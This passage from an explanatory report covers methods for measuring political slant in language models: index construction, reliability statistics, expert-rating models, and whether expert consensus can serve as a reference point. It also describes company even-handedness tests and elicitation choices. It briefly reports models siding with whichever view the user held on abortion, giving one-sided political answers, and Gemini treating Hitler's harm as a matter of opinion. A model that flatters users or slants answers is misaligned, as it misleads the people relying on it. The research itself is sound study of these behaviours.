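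The choice of formula hardly affects how countries compare in V-Dem's data. The official formula correlates at between 0.94 and 0.99 with five alternatives, including pure addition and pure multiplication. The formulas differ mainly in their average scores, so rankings of countries are more trustworthy than statements that a country has "reached 0.7". The agreement between formulas depends on the strong correlations among V-Dem's components, and would not hold for an index whose components are only weakly related.

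### Checking that the items belong together

If six items measure one construct, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σsᵢ² / s²)

Here k is the number of items, sᵢ² is the variance of the scores on item i across respondents, and s² is the variance of the respondents' total scores. For a weighted index, researchers multiply each item by its weight before calculating the variances. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. The more the items rise and fall together, the closer alpha gets to 1.

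When all items have the same variance, the formula depends only on k and the average correlation between items, r:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Six items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.72, just above the 0.7 that many researchers regard as acceptable. Twelve items with the same average correlation would give 0.84. A long questionnaire can therefore have a high alpha even when its items are only weakly correlated.

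Alpha is also a poor guide to whether an index combines separate constructs. Suppose the three humanitarian items correlate at 0.8 with one another, as do the three liberal items, but the two groups are uncorrelated. The average correlation across all 15 pairs is then 0.32 and alpha is 0.74, so the index would pass the usual test even though it measures two unrelated things.

To calculate alpha, researchers need respondents with a wide range of views, even if they later use the experts' average as the reference point. An expert panel is unsuitable because its members may agree so closely that there is little variation to analyze. If they all gave identical answers, alpha would be undefined.

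A graded response model gives a more detailed picture. It belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate a person's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. For an item with ordered answers, scored so that higher is more humanitarian-liberal, the model is:

P(answer is k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ × (θ − bᵢₖ)))

The respondent's level of humanitarian liberalism is θ, with 0 as the average. The threshold bᵢₖ is the level at which a respondent has an even chance of choosing option k or higher on item i. The discrimination aᵢ is how sharply the item separates people above the threshold from people below it. The probability of choosing exactly k is the probability of choosing k or higher minus the probability of choosing k + 1 or higher.

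Suppose the refugee item has a discrimination of 2 and its top two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.5. An average respondent has a 27 percent chance of choosing 4 or higher and a 5 percent chance of choosing 5, so the chance of choosing exactly 4 is 22 percent. A respondent at θ = 1 has a 46 percent chance of choosing exactly 4.

The model allows items to differ in difficulty. Almost everyone may agree that prisons should treat inmates decently, so agreement would reveal little, while far fewer may tolerate offensive speech. The model also gives more influence to items with high discrimination, meaning those whose answers most strongly reflect whatever the items have in common. In a polarized country, that could be partisanship, which might drive answers about refugees and foreign aid more than answers about free speech. The model would then give the free speech item little influence, and the index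 would move closer to measuring whether someone is on the left or right.

It is safer to set the weights from the definition and use the model to find items that behave oddly. V-Dem similarly uses factor analysis, a related statistical technique, to combine closely related ratings into components, then combines the components with formulas based on theories of democracy. Items that fit a statistical model well can still cover too little of the construct. Rovny and colleagues combined ratings of parties' support for judicial independence and for limits on executive power into one factor, but warned that these two items may not be enough to measure support for liberal democracy.

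### Experts who use the scale differently

Experts who see the same facts may still choose different numbers. One V-Dem question asks whether a country is free from political killings, with options from 0 (authorities do not respect this freedom) to 4 (they respect it fully). Option 2 is "somewhat" respected and option 3 is "mostly" respected, but *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) notes that "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly.'"

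The model assumes that each country has a true level, z, on a continuous scale. Each expert perceives that level with some error and then picks a category according to personal cut-offs. Suppose Mary and Bob both perceive a level of 0.8. Mary's cut-off for answering "mostly" (category 3) is 1.0, and Bob's is 0.5. Mary therefore answers 2 and Bob answers 3, for an average of 2.5. If Mary leaves the panel, the average rises to 3 even though nothing has changed in the country.

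The probability that expert r chooses category k is:

P(rating = k) = F(γᵣₖ − βᵣ × z) − F(γᵣ,ₖ₋₁ − βᵣ × z)

F is a cumulative probability curve, such as the normal distribution's. The γs are the expert's cut-offs, and βᵣ is how closely the expert's ratings follow the true level. If βᵣ is near zero, the ratings are mostly noise and have little effect on the model's estimates. The model is close to the graded response model, except that the country takes the place of the respondent and each expert takes the place of a question with its own difficulty and precision.

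To estimate the cut-offs, the model needs different experts to rate the same cases. Experts on the same country typically rate the same long period, but most experts rate only one country. If all the experts on Norway are lenient and all the experts on Chile are strict, the model cannot detect this from their ratings alone. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country, and about 600, or 12 percent, have rated more than one. Since 2016 it has also used anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries that any expert can rate. If Mary consistently rates these imaginary countries lower than Bob does, the model estimates that she is stricter and adjusts for it.

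Where such overlaps are scarce, the model relies on the assumptions that an expert's cut-offs resemble those of other experts on the same country, and that these resemble the world average. Its starting estimate for each country is the average of the ratings, weighted by the experts' stated confidence. The estimate moves away from that average only when the data support a change, and Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot correct differences between experts for which it has no evidence.

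For political killings in the Netherlands, for example, the model clearly separates the Nazi occupation from every other period since 1900. With plain averages of the ratings, the occupation's margins of error overlap substantially with those of all the other periods. In an earlier version of the model without the informed starting estimate, the Dutch score fell in 2013–2014, even though this was the only period in which every expert agreed that the country was free from political killings.

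V-Dem also counts any period in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation. Otherwise, experts who entered the same number for fifty years would look extraordinarily reliable. For the same reason, a hundred identical replies from a language model at temperature zero should not count as a hundred separate observations.

An expert survey on humanitarian liberalism could also use vignettes. The panel's 0.70 on refugees might reflect real reservations, or academics might simply avoid the ends of any scale. To check, researchers could describe a few imaginary people with different opinions about refugees and ask the experts to rate them on the same five points. An expert who gives even the most welcoming of these people only a 4 probably uses "agree" for stronger support than other experts do.

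### How accurate expert ratings are

Nobody can look up a party's true position, so researchers judge expert ratings by whether experts agree with one another and with other sources. For the 2010 Chapel Hill survey, Bakker, de Vries and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring party positions in Europe*, calculated the standard deviation of the experts' placements of each party and averaged these by country. On the general left–right scale, which runs from 0 to 10, the average was 0.89 for Germany and 1.28 for Latvia. On GAL–TAN, the averages were 1.62 and 2.20. Experts may have agreed less on GAL–TAN partly because it combines several issues, so two experts can have different ones in mind. They also agreed less about small parties.

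A standard deviation is hard to interpret without a benchmark. Lindstädt and colleagues recommend a measure of agreement that compares the variance of the ratings, S², with the variance that would result if experts chose their answers at random:

Agreement = 1 − S² / ((A² − 1) / 12)

A is the number of options. With 11 options, random answers have a variance of 10, so Germany's 0.89 corresponds to an agreement score of about 0.92 and Latvia's 2.20 to about 0.52. Researchers often treat values above 0.7 as strong agreement and values below 0.5 as weak. When Lindstädt and colleagues applied the measure to individual parties, they found high agreement mostly in northern and western Europe and almost none on many questions about Turkish parties.

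Averages can completely hide such disagreement. In the 2010 data, France's Front National and Poland's Civic Platform had similar average positions on economic policy, both right of center. The experts on Poland agreed about Civic Platform, but the French experts' ratings of the Front National covered almost the whole scale and formed two clusters, so the average was a position few of them had chosen.

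Agreement among experts can be low even when they see the parties the same way. Lindstädt and colleagues give an example in which one expert rates three parties 10, 8 and 6, another rates them 8, 6 and 4, and a third rates them 4, 2 and 0. The experts give every party different scores but agree on the order of the parties and the distances between them. A model like V-Dem's can correct this kind of disagreement, but it can do little when experts put the parties in different orders.

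If experts make independent errors that center on a party's true position, averaging more of their answers brings the result closer to it. Lindstädt and colleagues therefore go too far when they also argue that adding experts does nothing to improve the measurement. But adding experts doesn't correct a misconception they share, and a small standard error can then make the estimate look more accurate than it is.

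Expert ratings mostly agree with other sources. Bakker and colleagues cite earlier research in which expert ratings correlated highly with the judgments of members of parliament, and separate expert surveys gave similar results. In *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues compared Chapel Hill's left–right scores with the positions voters assigned to the same parties. The correlation was above 0.7 in every period they studied. The correlation with scores based on party manifestos varied more, from 0.44 for elections between 2005 and 2009 to 0.73 in 2019.

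Ecker et al. (2021) describe a long dispute among political scientists over whether to trust documents or experts when the two differ. On European integration, Marks, Hooghe and colleagues (2007), in *Crossvalidating data on party positioning on European integration*, found expert surveys the most accurate of the sources they compared. They also found that experts and manifestos share some of their errors, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

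None of these sources measures change very well. Di Leo and colleagues found that changes in manifesto and voter scores between elections mostly did not track changes in expert scores. Parties differ from each other much more than any one party moves, so errors that hardly affect a ranking can hide a trend. An index that distinguishes well between very different language models might likewise be useless for detecting a small change from one version to the next.

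### Language models as raters

Language models can now do much of the rating. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score 235 party manifestos in 21 languages on six policy issues. Each model wrote a short English summary of what each manifesto said about each issue. Each model then scored all three summaries on a seven-point scale, once with examples of correct scores and once without. The researchers averaged the scores, up to 18 for each manifesto and issue.

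For most issues, these averages correlated with the experts' averages at between 0.87 and 0.92. To estimate the highest correlation they could expect, Benoit and colleagues repeatedly split an expert panel in half at random and compared the halves, which typically correlated at about 0.90. They concluded that the models had reached or nearly reached this ceiling. The models did very well, but the real ceiling is probably a little higher, because half a panel is noisier than a whole one. If two halves correlate at 0.90, the standard correction, 2r / (1 + r), predicts a correlation of about 0.95 between two full panels.

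They did worse on decentralization because almost every manifesto supported some form of it, while the experts placed parties across the whole scale. Experts apparently know about positions that parties prefer not to publish. Neither a person nor a program can recover those positions from the manifesto alone.

The scores might reflect the models' prior knowledge of the parties rather than the text. To test this, Benoit and colleagues removed party names from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated with the originals at 0.99. But prior knowledge could already have shaped the summaries, which the models had written from the original manifestos. GPT-4o in particular tended to fill gaps by inferring a party's position from its general ideology. The poor result on decentralization is better evidence that the models used the text, since scores based only on the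 parties' reputations should have matched the experts there too.

Rovny and colleagues note that experts remain the standard in this research, since studies still check model-generated placements against Chapel Hill scores. A high correlation therefore shows that a model can reproduce expert judgment, but it cannot show that the model is more accurate than the experts. It is also evidence only of how well the model rates parties. A model can place every party in Europe correctly on refugees and still give any answer when asked for its own position on the refugee item.

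## Expert consensus as a reference point and its alternatives

In the invented six-item index, the experts' own answers score 76 out of 100. Anyone who calls a model that scores 50 "biased" or "wrong" on that basis must first show that the experts agree with one another and that their agreement gives other people a reason to accept the answers.

### Measuring agreement

The mean of a panel's answers doesn't measure how much the experts agree. On a five-point item, the mean is 3 if every expert answers 3, and also if half answer 1 and half answer 5. A model that answers 3 matches the mean in both cases, but in the second case no expert gave that answer.

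The experts' average of 2.2 on the refugee item is just as ambiguous. It could mean that 80 percent of them answered 2 and 20 percent answered 3, or that 70 percent answered 1 and 30 percent answered 5. Either way, the item contributes 0.70 to the index.

The simplest addition to the mean is the share in agreement, the percentage of experts who choose "agree" or "strongly agree". *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists* (Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala, 2024) reports this share for 200 scholars who work on medical ethics. 95 percent agreed that patients should be allowed to refuse beneficial treatment, but only 35 percent agreed that children with gender dysphoria should have access to puberty blockers. A low share in agreement does not by itself mean that most experts disagreed. On puberty blockers, 33.5 percent disagreed and 31.5 percent could not say or did not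 know enough about the issue.

Entropy takes all the answers into account. It measures how evenly they spread across the options:

H = −Σ pₖ × log(pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of experts who choose option k, and options that nobody chooses count as zero. H is 0 if everyone chooses the same option. It reaches its maximum, log(K), if all K options are equally popular. A measure of consensus that runs from 0 to 1 is therefore:

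Consensus = 1 − H / log(K)

With three options (agree, disagree, cannot say), the answers about puberty blockers give a consensus of 0.001, which is as close to zero as a real survey is likely to get. The answers about refusing treatment give a consensus of at least 0.79, no matter how the remaining 5 percent are divided.

Entropy has a serious flaw for this purpose, because it ignores the order of the options. A panel split evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree" gets the same result as one split between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". William Tastle and Mark Wierman proposed a variant that takes distance into account:

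Consensus = 1 + Σ pₖ × log₂(1 − |k − m| / d)

In this formula, m is the mean answer and d is the width of the scale, which is 4 for answers from 1 to 5. The table shows all of these measures for six imaginary panels.

| Answers | Mean | Share in agreement | Consensus (entropy) | Consensus (with distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 | 3 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Half 1, half 5 | 3 | 50% | 0.57 | 0 |
| A fifth for each option | 3 | 40% | 0 | 0.43 |
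| Half 4, half 5 | 4.5 | 100% | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 80% answer 2, 20% answer 3 | 2.2 | 0% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 70% answer 1, 30% answer 5 | 2.2 | 30% | 0.62 | 0.12 |

The last two rows are the possible panels behind the refugee item. Their ordinary entropy is nearly the same, but the variant that accounts for distance shows that one panel mostly agrees and the other is deeply divided.

Small panels can look united by chance. If 60 percent of a profession agrees with a statement, five members picked at random will all agree with it about 8 percent of the time.

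### When a different answer is an error

The argument for treating experts as the standard goes like this:

1. The experts agree about the item.
2. They agree because of what they know.
3. The item is one that knowledge can settle.
4. So the further a model is from their answer, the more mistaken it is.

If any of the premises fails, the distance shows only that the model and the panel differ.

The argument works well for the claim that foods from genetically modified crops are as safe to eat as other foods. In a 2015 Pew Research Center report, 88 percent of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered genetically modified foods safe, compared with 37 percent of American adults. Many of these scientists work in unrelated fields and were probably relying on colleagues with relevant knowledge. Toxicologists, nutritionists and plant biologists can check the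 claim by different methods, and anyone who proved that a common food was harmful would become famous. Evidence can also settle the claim, because it is about how risks compare, not how much risk is acceptable. A model that rejects it is therefore making a mistake. Scientists have much less authority on whether shops should label such food, because that depends partly on how much people value choice.

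Whether to raise the minimum wage is a question of both facts and values. In 2013, the University of Chicago's IGM Forum asked a panel of prominent economists about raising the US federal minimum to $9 an hour. About a third agreed that this would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and almost as many disagreed, so there was no expert consensus on the factual question to use as a reference point. Yet nearly half of the panel thought the increase was desirable, and only about a tenth thought it wasn't. Supporters may have expected any job losses to be small compared with the gains. They may also have cared more about the pay of the poorest workers than about efficiency, which is a value judgment on which expertise in economics gives no special authority.

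Better evidence would settle only part of the question. Even if every economist agreed that a minimum wage increase would raise the pay of a million people and cost 20,000 others their jobs, someone would still have to decide whether it was worth it. Researchers should therefore split the item into a factual question and a value question. They can compare a model's estimate of the employment effect with the full range of economists' estimates, and criticize the model as overconfident if its answer treats job losses as certain or ruled out. If its answers also support or oppose the increase, they can report how far that position is from the economists' without calling the difference an error.

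Assisted dying is a harder case still, because most of the experts surveyed accept it but many dissent. In Pierson and colleagues' survey of 824 American bioethicists, 59 percent agreed that clinicians may help patients end their lives on request. Räsänen and colleagues compare this with their own survey of 200 scholars, in which 73.5 percent accepted voluntary active euthanasia.

The agreement also probably does not come from knowledge. Räsänen and colleagues found that 75 percent of theists in their sample rejected voluntary euthanasia, compared with 3.7 percent of atheists, although both groups publish in the same field. Knowledge can settle some relevant questions, such as whether legalization leads to pressure on disabled patients, but people who agreed on all of them could still disagree about whether a person may choose to die.

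Experts nearly agree on some moral items, such as the right to refuse treatment, which 95 percent supported. Pierson and colleagues also found the most agreement on this issue. A model whose answers favored forcing treatment on competent adults would be far from almost every expert. But calling it mistaken for that reason assumes that bioethicists know more than other people about what is right.

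### Whether moral experts exist

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. About 88 percent believed that philosophers are better than other people at analyzing moral problems, but respondents were much more divided on whether philosophers are better at judging what is right. An estimated 49 percent thought philosophers have both advantages, 39 percent thought they are better only at analysis, and 11 percent thought they have neither.

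The 49 percent figure matters more than the 88 percent figure for deciding whether to use philosophers as a reference point. Skill in analysis would make philosophers useful for screening items, because they might notice that a question about hate speech combines a moral claim with a legal one. But a model's distance from their answers is an error only if they are also better judges.

The paper suggests that philosophers' belief in their own moral expertise may be some evidence that they have it, since they know their own abilities well, much as doctors do. The comparison is weak because a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis often finds out when the patient gets worse, while a philosopher who reaches a wrong moral conclusion may never find out. Philosophers also have an interest in believing that their training works.

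*Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* offers a better argument. It holds that philosophers who understand moral problems better must also judge them better, because someone who sees an inconsistency or a consequence that others miss should, other things being equal, reach better conclusions. This seems right for questions that people get wrong through confusion. It doesn't help much with euthanasia, where the theists and atheists probably understand each other's arguments but disagree about their weight.

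Experiments have found that philosophers' immediate reactions to moral questions have only a small advantage over laypeople's. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a test of framing effects, in which people answer the same question differently depending on how it is worded. In the best-known scenario, participants choose between two programs against a disease, with the results described either as lives saved or as deaths. By a strict statistical standard, framing affected moral philosophers in one of the five scenarios and laypeople in two. By a looser standard, it affected philosophers in three and laypeople in four. An expert in chess or mathematics would outperform a beginner by far more. However, the test is of limited relevance because philosophers' claim to expertise rests more on careful reasoning than on intuition.

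Skepticism about moral expertise may have political causes too. *Liberal–democratic values and philosophers' beliefs about moral expertise* (2023), which extends the data on the same 4,087 philosophers, found more skepticism in societies with more support for liberal-democratic values. One possible explanation is motivated reasoning, in which philosophers who dislike the idea of experts overruling citizens conclude that there are no moral experts. That conclusion wouldn't follow, because some people could be better moral judges even in a society that gives everyone one vote. But a correlation across societies is weak evidence about how any individual philosopher reasons, and the skeptics could be right for other reasons.

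### Objections to using a panel

Critics often worry that a panel's answers reflect its politics. In the survey by Räsänen and colleagues, 83 percent wanted universal healthcare in the United States, 82 percent wanted to decriminalize marijuana, and 85.5 percent rejected the death penalty. An American political quiz would place most of these respondents on the left. Defenders of expert panels can reply that knowledge might have led the respondents to these views. Researchers can test this reply by comparing experts whose politics differ. If progressive and conservative toxicologists agree about genetically modified crops, politics does not explain their answer. The gap between theists and atheists on euthanasia shows that background beliefs matter a great deal on that question.

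With a gap that large, whoever recruits the panel can determine the result. At the rates that Räsänen and colleagues report, 18 percent of a panel with four atheists for every theist would oppose voluntary euthanasia, compared with 61 percent if the proportions were reversed. Designers can reduce the scope for manipulation by publishing their recruitment rule in advance and breaking down the answers by religion and politics, but this doesn't tell them which mix is right. For a panel on food safety, they can look for people with a record of accurate findings, but there is no comparable record for ethics.

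Experts in the same profession can also differ by country. *Bioethical differences between drug addiction treatment professionals* compares 246 specialists in Russia with 92 elsewhere. Of those in Russia, 41.5 percent supported legal euthanasia for terminally ill patients, compared with 69.6 percent of the others.

Opinions also change over time. According to Gallup figures in *Medical Aid in Dying*, American support for a painless death for incurable patients rose from 37 percent in 1947 to 75 percent in the early 1990s. These figures describe the public, but there is little reason to think experts are immune to such changes. A respondent who supported the practice throughout would have moved from the minority to the majority.

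Scientists also revise their conclusions without discrediting their fields, but toxicologists, for example, can usually point to the finding that changed their minds. It is much less clear what finding the Russian specialists lacked.

The deepest objection to using expert consensus as a reference point is the gap between facts and values. Elster (2023), in *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts*, considers two ways for moral experts to advise governments without asking politicians to defer to them. Politicians could assess the experts' arguments for themselves, but Elster thinks anyone who proposes this underestimates how complex moral arguments are. Or the experts could take the more technical role of working out which concrete positions follow from values the politicians already hold.

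An index of humanitarian liberalism could use experts in this technical way because its definition already specifies the values. Researchers would ask the panel how a committed humanitarian liberal would answer the refugee item, regardless of the panelists' own views. Experts on liberal thought can reasonably claim to know that answer. The distance between a model's answer and the panel's would then measure how far the model is from humanitarian liberalism, but not whether it ought to be closer.

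### The public, the middle and the parties

Using the public average as the reference point has democratic appeal and removes the need to choose a panel of experts. Santurkar and colleagues took this approach when they compared models with the American public's answers to Pew polls. Experts still have some influence, since they choose the topics and write the questions. Santurkar describes this as an advantage of such polls in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*.

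The public is a poor standard for factual items. A model that matched American adults on genetically modified food in 2015 would have been wrong more often than one that matched the scientists. On moral items, the public average varies by country and period, as an expert average does. It may also describe a position that few people hold, so researchers should compare the whole distribution of answers.

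The middle of the scale, which is 50 on the six-item index, is a simpler reference point because it requires no survey. But its meaning depends on how the items are worded. If "Prisons should treat all inmates decently" were changed to "Prisons should be as comfortable as hotels", most supporters of humane punishment would disagree with the item, and a neutral answer to it would mean something different.

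Strong agreement with all six items gives a score of 50, so a score near the middle doesn't necessarily indicate moderate opinions. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* similarly finds that models' small overall lean results from extreme positions that cancel out.

Researchers can also use the average score of a country's political parties as the reference point. If the two largest parties score 60 and 90 on the index, the average is 75. If a nationalist party with a score of 15 then enters parliament and gets equal weight, the average falls to 55, and a model that scores 75 no longer looks balanced but 20 points too high. Weighting parties by their votes makes such jumps smaller, but the reference point then moves at every election.

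Researchers can also treat parties equally without giving the model a position, by checking whether it serves supporters of each party equally well.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI test even-handedness

Anthropic's test takes this approach with the pairs of opposing requests described earlier. Anthropic counts a pair as even-handed if the model gives both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. A pair would fail if the model wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's.

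Two further measures record how often a response acknowledges opposing arguments and how often the model refuses to help. Their results can be quite different from those of the main measure. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 percent of pairs but acknowledged opposing arguments in only 35 percent of its responses. The lower figure is not necessarily a fault, because a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments.

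Anthropic has continued to run the test before each launch. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives even-handedness scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Anthropic released the next Opus model, 4.8, it reported that the model was substantially more likely than 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. Several models now score so close to the maximum on even-handedness, the main measure, that it does little to distinguish them.

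OpenAI's definition covers more kinds of behaviour, including expressing personal opinions. Its test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal version to an emotionally charged conservative one. In the neutral question on immigration, the user asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user describes an invasion and asks why the government doesn't use the military.

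OpenAI uses GPT-5 thinking to grade each response from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models improved on their predecessors by about 30 percent. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above 0. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

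OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses to real users show any political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure can understate how often political responses are biased. If one response in a hundred were political, the same estimate would allow bias in up to 1 percent of the political ones.

Both companies used a language model as the grader. Anthropic checked its results with other models as graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness in 92 percent of cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed in only 85 percent. But graders that agree can still miss the same problems or apply different standards. The two models disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one was polite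 and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

In his essay *AI's Political Architecture*, the political economist Andrew Hall argues that companies should not use their own models as judges. A model may not detect a slant it shares, and the public has little reason to trust a company that grades itself. Hall also reports that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. GPT-5's broad agreement with Claude only partly addresses the concern about self-grading, since both models could have the same slant.

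### Slant as users perceive it

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had users judge the political slant of AI models. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. They showed Americans pairs of answers, without naming the models, and asked which way each answer leaned. In total, 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

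*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents judged almost every model to be left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw a slant towards the Democrats in nearly all the models, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Respondents saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. xAI's models came second, even though the company emphasizes unbiased answers. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

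When asked whether to abolish the death penalty, for example, one of Alibaba's models answered that abolition "promotes fairness" and shows that life is always valuable. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents judged the answer to be left-leaning. An answer from Google that gave strong arguments on both sides seemed neutral to them.

When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less slanted and better, and Republicans became somewhat more interested in using the models. In a later round, covering the major models released by late summer 2025, Hall and his colleagues found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality. But Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party more highly than the other two groups did.

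In that round, Americans rated Grok as the most left-leaning of the major models, but Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness on Anthropic's test. The two results are compatible because a model can treat opposing requests equally and still lean left when it answers a neutral question.

Perceived slant is useful to a company that wants people of all parties to trust its product, but it has limits as a standard. It depends on who the respondents are, and these were all American. It can also penalize accuracy, since some people might perceive a plain statement of fact as biased, as Hall told Harrison. Partly to avoid this problem, the researchers chose questions whose answers depend on values, so the results cannot show how people would react to an unwelcome fact.

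Hall also accepts that a neutral tone can be absurd. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that this was for each person to decide. Google soon fixed the problem.

### Whether neutrality is possible

All of these alternatives try to define a neutral position or neutral conduct. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that nobody can fully achieve either. Moderate views between left and right are also political. Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which some political movements reject. There are also technical obstacles. Developers train models on human writing and ratings, both of which have slants. And since a model's output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can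 still give a particular user a slanted answer.

The philosophical part of this argument rules out neutrality between all possible views, but not between two specified parties on a specified set of questions, which is what most tests try to measure. Fisher and colleagues allow for this by treating neutrality as a matter of degree, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality, and the table applies each one to the question of whether a country may turn away refugees.

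| Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The model explains what a refugee is | The user may be frustrated, and even a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable positions | Someone has to decide which positions are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model takes a position and labels its slant | The answer is still slanted |
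| Uniform neutrality | The model gives every user much the same answer | Users have less control |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their politics | Different views do not get impartial treatment |
| System transparency | The company discloses the model's general slant | The answers are still slanted |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different models on the market give different answers | Users may find the range of answers confusing |

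Some of these approximations of neutrality conflict. Uniform neutrality forbids the adjustment to each user that reflective neutrality requires. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, OpenAI's GPT took whichever side the user was on, which came close to reflective neutrality but completely failed uniform neutrality. A researcher who reports that a model "is not neutral" therefore has to say which approximation it failed.

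Fisher and colleagues also doubt that more neutrality is always better. If the sources on one side of an issue are less reliable, giving both sides equal space means including more misinformation. This matters most for items like the one on genetically modified crops, where a balanced answer would mislead the user.

### One score, several verdicts

Suppose that a model gives the whole-number answer closest to the experts' average on each of the six items. It answers 4 on foreign aid, 2 on refugees, 4 on prisons, 3 on free speech, 5 on private conduct and 2 on due process, for a score of 75. Suppose also that the public average is 58 and that the two largest parties score 60 and 90. Commentators could then describe the same answers in very different ways:

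| Reference point | Value | Distance | Likely description of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert average | 76 | −1 | "Correct" |
| Halfway between the parties | 75 | 0 | "Centrist" |
| Public average | 58 | +17 | "Biased" |
| Middle of the scale | 50 | +25 | "Very biased" |

In a country whose main parties score 35 and 65, the model would be more humanitarian-liberal than either of them, so it would not be centrist there. Users' perceptions of the model are harder to predict from its score because they depend on how it explains its answers. If it gave a fair account of the case for turning refugees away and then disagreed, some users might see little slant.

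"Correct" is the description with the weakest support. All six items concern what governments, prisons or police should do, so knowledge alone cannot settle them. The experts may also disagree with each other. If their average of 2.2 on refugees comes from a panel in which 70 percent answered 1 and 30 percent answered 5, the model's answer of 2 is close to the average, but no expert gave it.

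## How a questionnaire is given to a language model and scored

The score of 75 in the last example was calculated on the assumption that the model gave one clear answer to each of the six items. To get answers from a real system, researchers must decide which version to test, how to ask the questions, what form the answers may take, and what to do when the model declines to answer. These decisions make up the elicitation, and two careful teams can make them differently and publish different scores for the same model.

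### Which system to test

Researchers can test a base model, a post-trained model or a finished product. Testing a base model helps show what post-training changes, but base models answer questionnaires poorly. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) put political statements to a range of models in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, and the base models gave no reliable answers. Santurkar and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the probability that a model assigned to each answer option.

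Most studies test a post-trained model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts to the model and collect the replies. The researcher writes the instructions, can often set the temperature, and can ask thousands of questions cheaply. But the public product may add a hidden system prompt, search the web, or pass the question to one of several models, so its answers can differ from the API's.

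*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to identical prompts sent through the API and the chatbot interface. It covers seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems and nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user). Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers matched slightly more often. Some gaps were much larger, such as 28 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the sycophancy test. Adding approximate copies of the hidden system prompts to the API requests hardly reduced the accuracy gap.

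None of these tests was a political questionnaire, and Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both routes led to the same version of a model. But some evidence suggests that questionnaires have the same problem. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) finds that seven models gave less hostile answers to psychological questionnaires through the API than through the other route.

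A study of what ChatGPT's users see should therefore test ChatGPT itself, with memory and personalization switched off unless the study is examining them. Testing this way is slow. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that rate, running a 62-item questionnaire four times in each of three languages takes about 15 hours.

### Putting the questions

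Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) provide a well-documented example in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language, at a temperature of 0.5. Each model had to reply with a single number from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 3 ("strongly agree"). Of the 3,720 planned requests, eight failed for technical reasons and one produced a reply that was not a number. The team left these nine out and did not estimate the missing answers.

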